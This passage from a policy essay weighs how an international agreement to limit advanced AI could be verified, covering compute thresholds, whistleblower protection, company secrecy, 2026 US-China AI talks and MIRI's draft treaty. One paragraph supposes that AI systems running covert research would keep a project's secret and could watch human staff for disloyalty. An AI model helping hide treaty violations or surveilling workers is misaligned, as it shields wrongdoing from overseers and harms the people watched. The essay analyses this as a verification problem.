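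Scher and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate is old for such a fast-moving field, but it shows why a delay in proving a violation could matter. Their draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 such chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Strong proof of Iraq's biological programme, one of the quicker cases, took four years to get. After four years of threefold annual improvements, an ability that once required 10²⁴ operations would take 81 times less computing, and the 16 chips could reach it in about three weeks.

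Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have saved about two years' worth of computing. If AI systems took over most AI research, the decisive advances might take only months.

The draft agreement sets much shorter deadlines than the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). An accused government would have five days to explain itself, instead of the CWC's ten, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. These deadlines would shorten the wait between suspicion and proof, but they would help only once someone suspects a violation.

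### Fewer people to keep the secret

Insiders provided much of the best evidence in the earlier cases. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, exposure within a year is almost certain. With 69 the chance is 50 per cent, and with ten it is just under 10 per cent. Biopreparat's long secrecy suggests that the individual chance could be far lower than 1 per cent in a closed state.

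AI projects already depend on fairly few specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. AI systems could reduce the number further by doing the programming and research themselves. They would probably be less likely than people to expose a violation, because they have no families to take abroad and their operators can read everything they write and erase their memories. AI systems could also monitor the remaining staff for signs of disloyalty.

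A covert AI project would need people to buy chips, maintain the building and approve the money. Many of them might believe a cover story, as some staff at Soviet institutes may have.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more valuable. For example, if a government hid its real telephone calls among ten times as many convincing fakes, interception might be useless without an agent who knew which calls were real. He also thinks that many potential sources have doubts about their work on AI, and that some care more about AI's dangers than about which country wins.

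These are good reasons to look for human sources, but they don't show that spies would find a hidden project in time. Mulligan himself expects AI surveillance to make meeting agents harder and AI tools to help informants invent convincing stories. A fabricator like Curveball could supply fake documents and videos. Mulligan also accepts that human sources become less valuable as fewer people have access to the secrets.

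Whistleblower protection could make each insider more likely to talk. MIRI's draft would cover employees, officials, suppliers and their families, cancel any contract that forbade them to report violations, and treat retaliation as a breach of the agreement. It would also offer them asylum, which matters most for closed states, because a government hiding a project is unlikely to protect the person who reveals it. One precedent is an American law of 1992 that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists.

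Scher and colleagues leave out cash rewards, which they think governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country. A closed state might well see asylum the same way.

### Secrets inside companies

A government could sign an agreement sincerely and still be in breach because of one of its companies. AI companies know far more than outsiders about their unreleased systems. Even for published models, Scher and colleagues had confident estimates of the training computation in only some cases. They also could not find enough information to count the technical staff at two leading American companies, Anthropic and xAI.

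A company might keep its best system secret to speed up its own research, or to avoid alarming regulators and rivals. It would have to give up some revenue, explain its spending to investors and trust its staff to keep quiet. In an open state, those staff can resign and talk to a journalist. This safeguard can fail when very few people know the secret, as it did for years with the CIA's toxins. Baker and colleagues also cite a 2024 press report that an AI company had suppressed whistleblowers.

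Company secrecy limits what governments can tell each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and an incident involving an unreleased system may be known only to the company.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The September agreement also created a forum for talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before their release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump had said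 in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

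None of these announcements limits AI development or provides for inspections. They most resemble the BWC's yearly exchanges of information, which can reduce misunderstandings but depend on each government's honesty. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether a person really considered a target before approving it.

### What MIRI's draft takes from arms control

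MIRI's draft goes much further, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it. The draft's weaknesses are still useful to study, because any serious agreement would face the same questions.

The draft takes its ban on interfering with national technical means almost word for word from the ABM Treaty. That rule worked well for satellites, which stay outside the other party's territory and systems. But the draft's definition of national technical means also includes cyber capabilities. A government that found foreign hackers in a data centre's network could not easily tell whether they were checking compliance or stealing an AI system, and would probably cut off their access either way.

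The draft's challenge inspections are weaker than the CWC's, on which Scher and colleagues modelled them. The CWC's executive council can stop an inspection only by a large majority. Under the draft, every council member must approve an inspection, and the first two members would be the United States and China. Each could block an inspection of its own sites, just as the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation under the BWC. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The United States and China might insist on these terms, but the terms would protect the two countries that could most easily run a large secret project. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence about the other.

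The draft also plans for what happens after detection, a problem that Iklé thought governments neglected. Parties could impose sanctions, sabotage computers or, as a last resort, bomb data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A government that did any of this would have to say what would make it stop, and could not use these measures to overthrow a regime. Both rules address a failure in dealing with Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had little reason to think that complying would end his punishment.

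However, the draft allows force on "credible evidence", and many governments thought the evidence against Iraq was credible in 2003. The threat of force would also be much less believable against China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons.

### Is imperfect verification enough?

Supporters of an agreement can argue that it doesn't need perfect verification, because several weak methods can be strong together. If six independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one would detect it. A government that wanted to avoid notice would also have to keep its project small, which would slow it down. Without an agreement, it could build as much as it liked in the open.

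The opposing argument is that one failure could be too many. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons. They think that superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once" and that a halt might have to last for decades. If a hidden project had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in 30 years would be 26 per cent.

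Both arguments can be right, because they concern different aims. Imperfect verification could be enough for an agreement to slow the race, as long as the open projects stayed well ahead of any hidden one. It could not guarantee a permanent ban, though it might delay superintelligence long enough for people to make it safer. If algorithms keep improving, the case for accepting imperfect verification weakens with time, because the smallest dangerous project becomes easier to hide.
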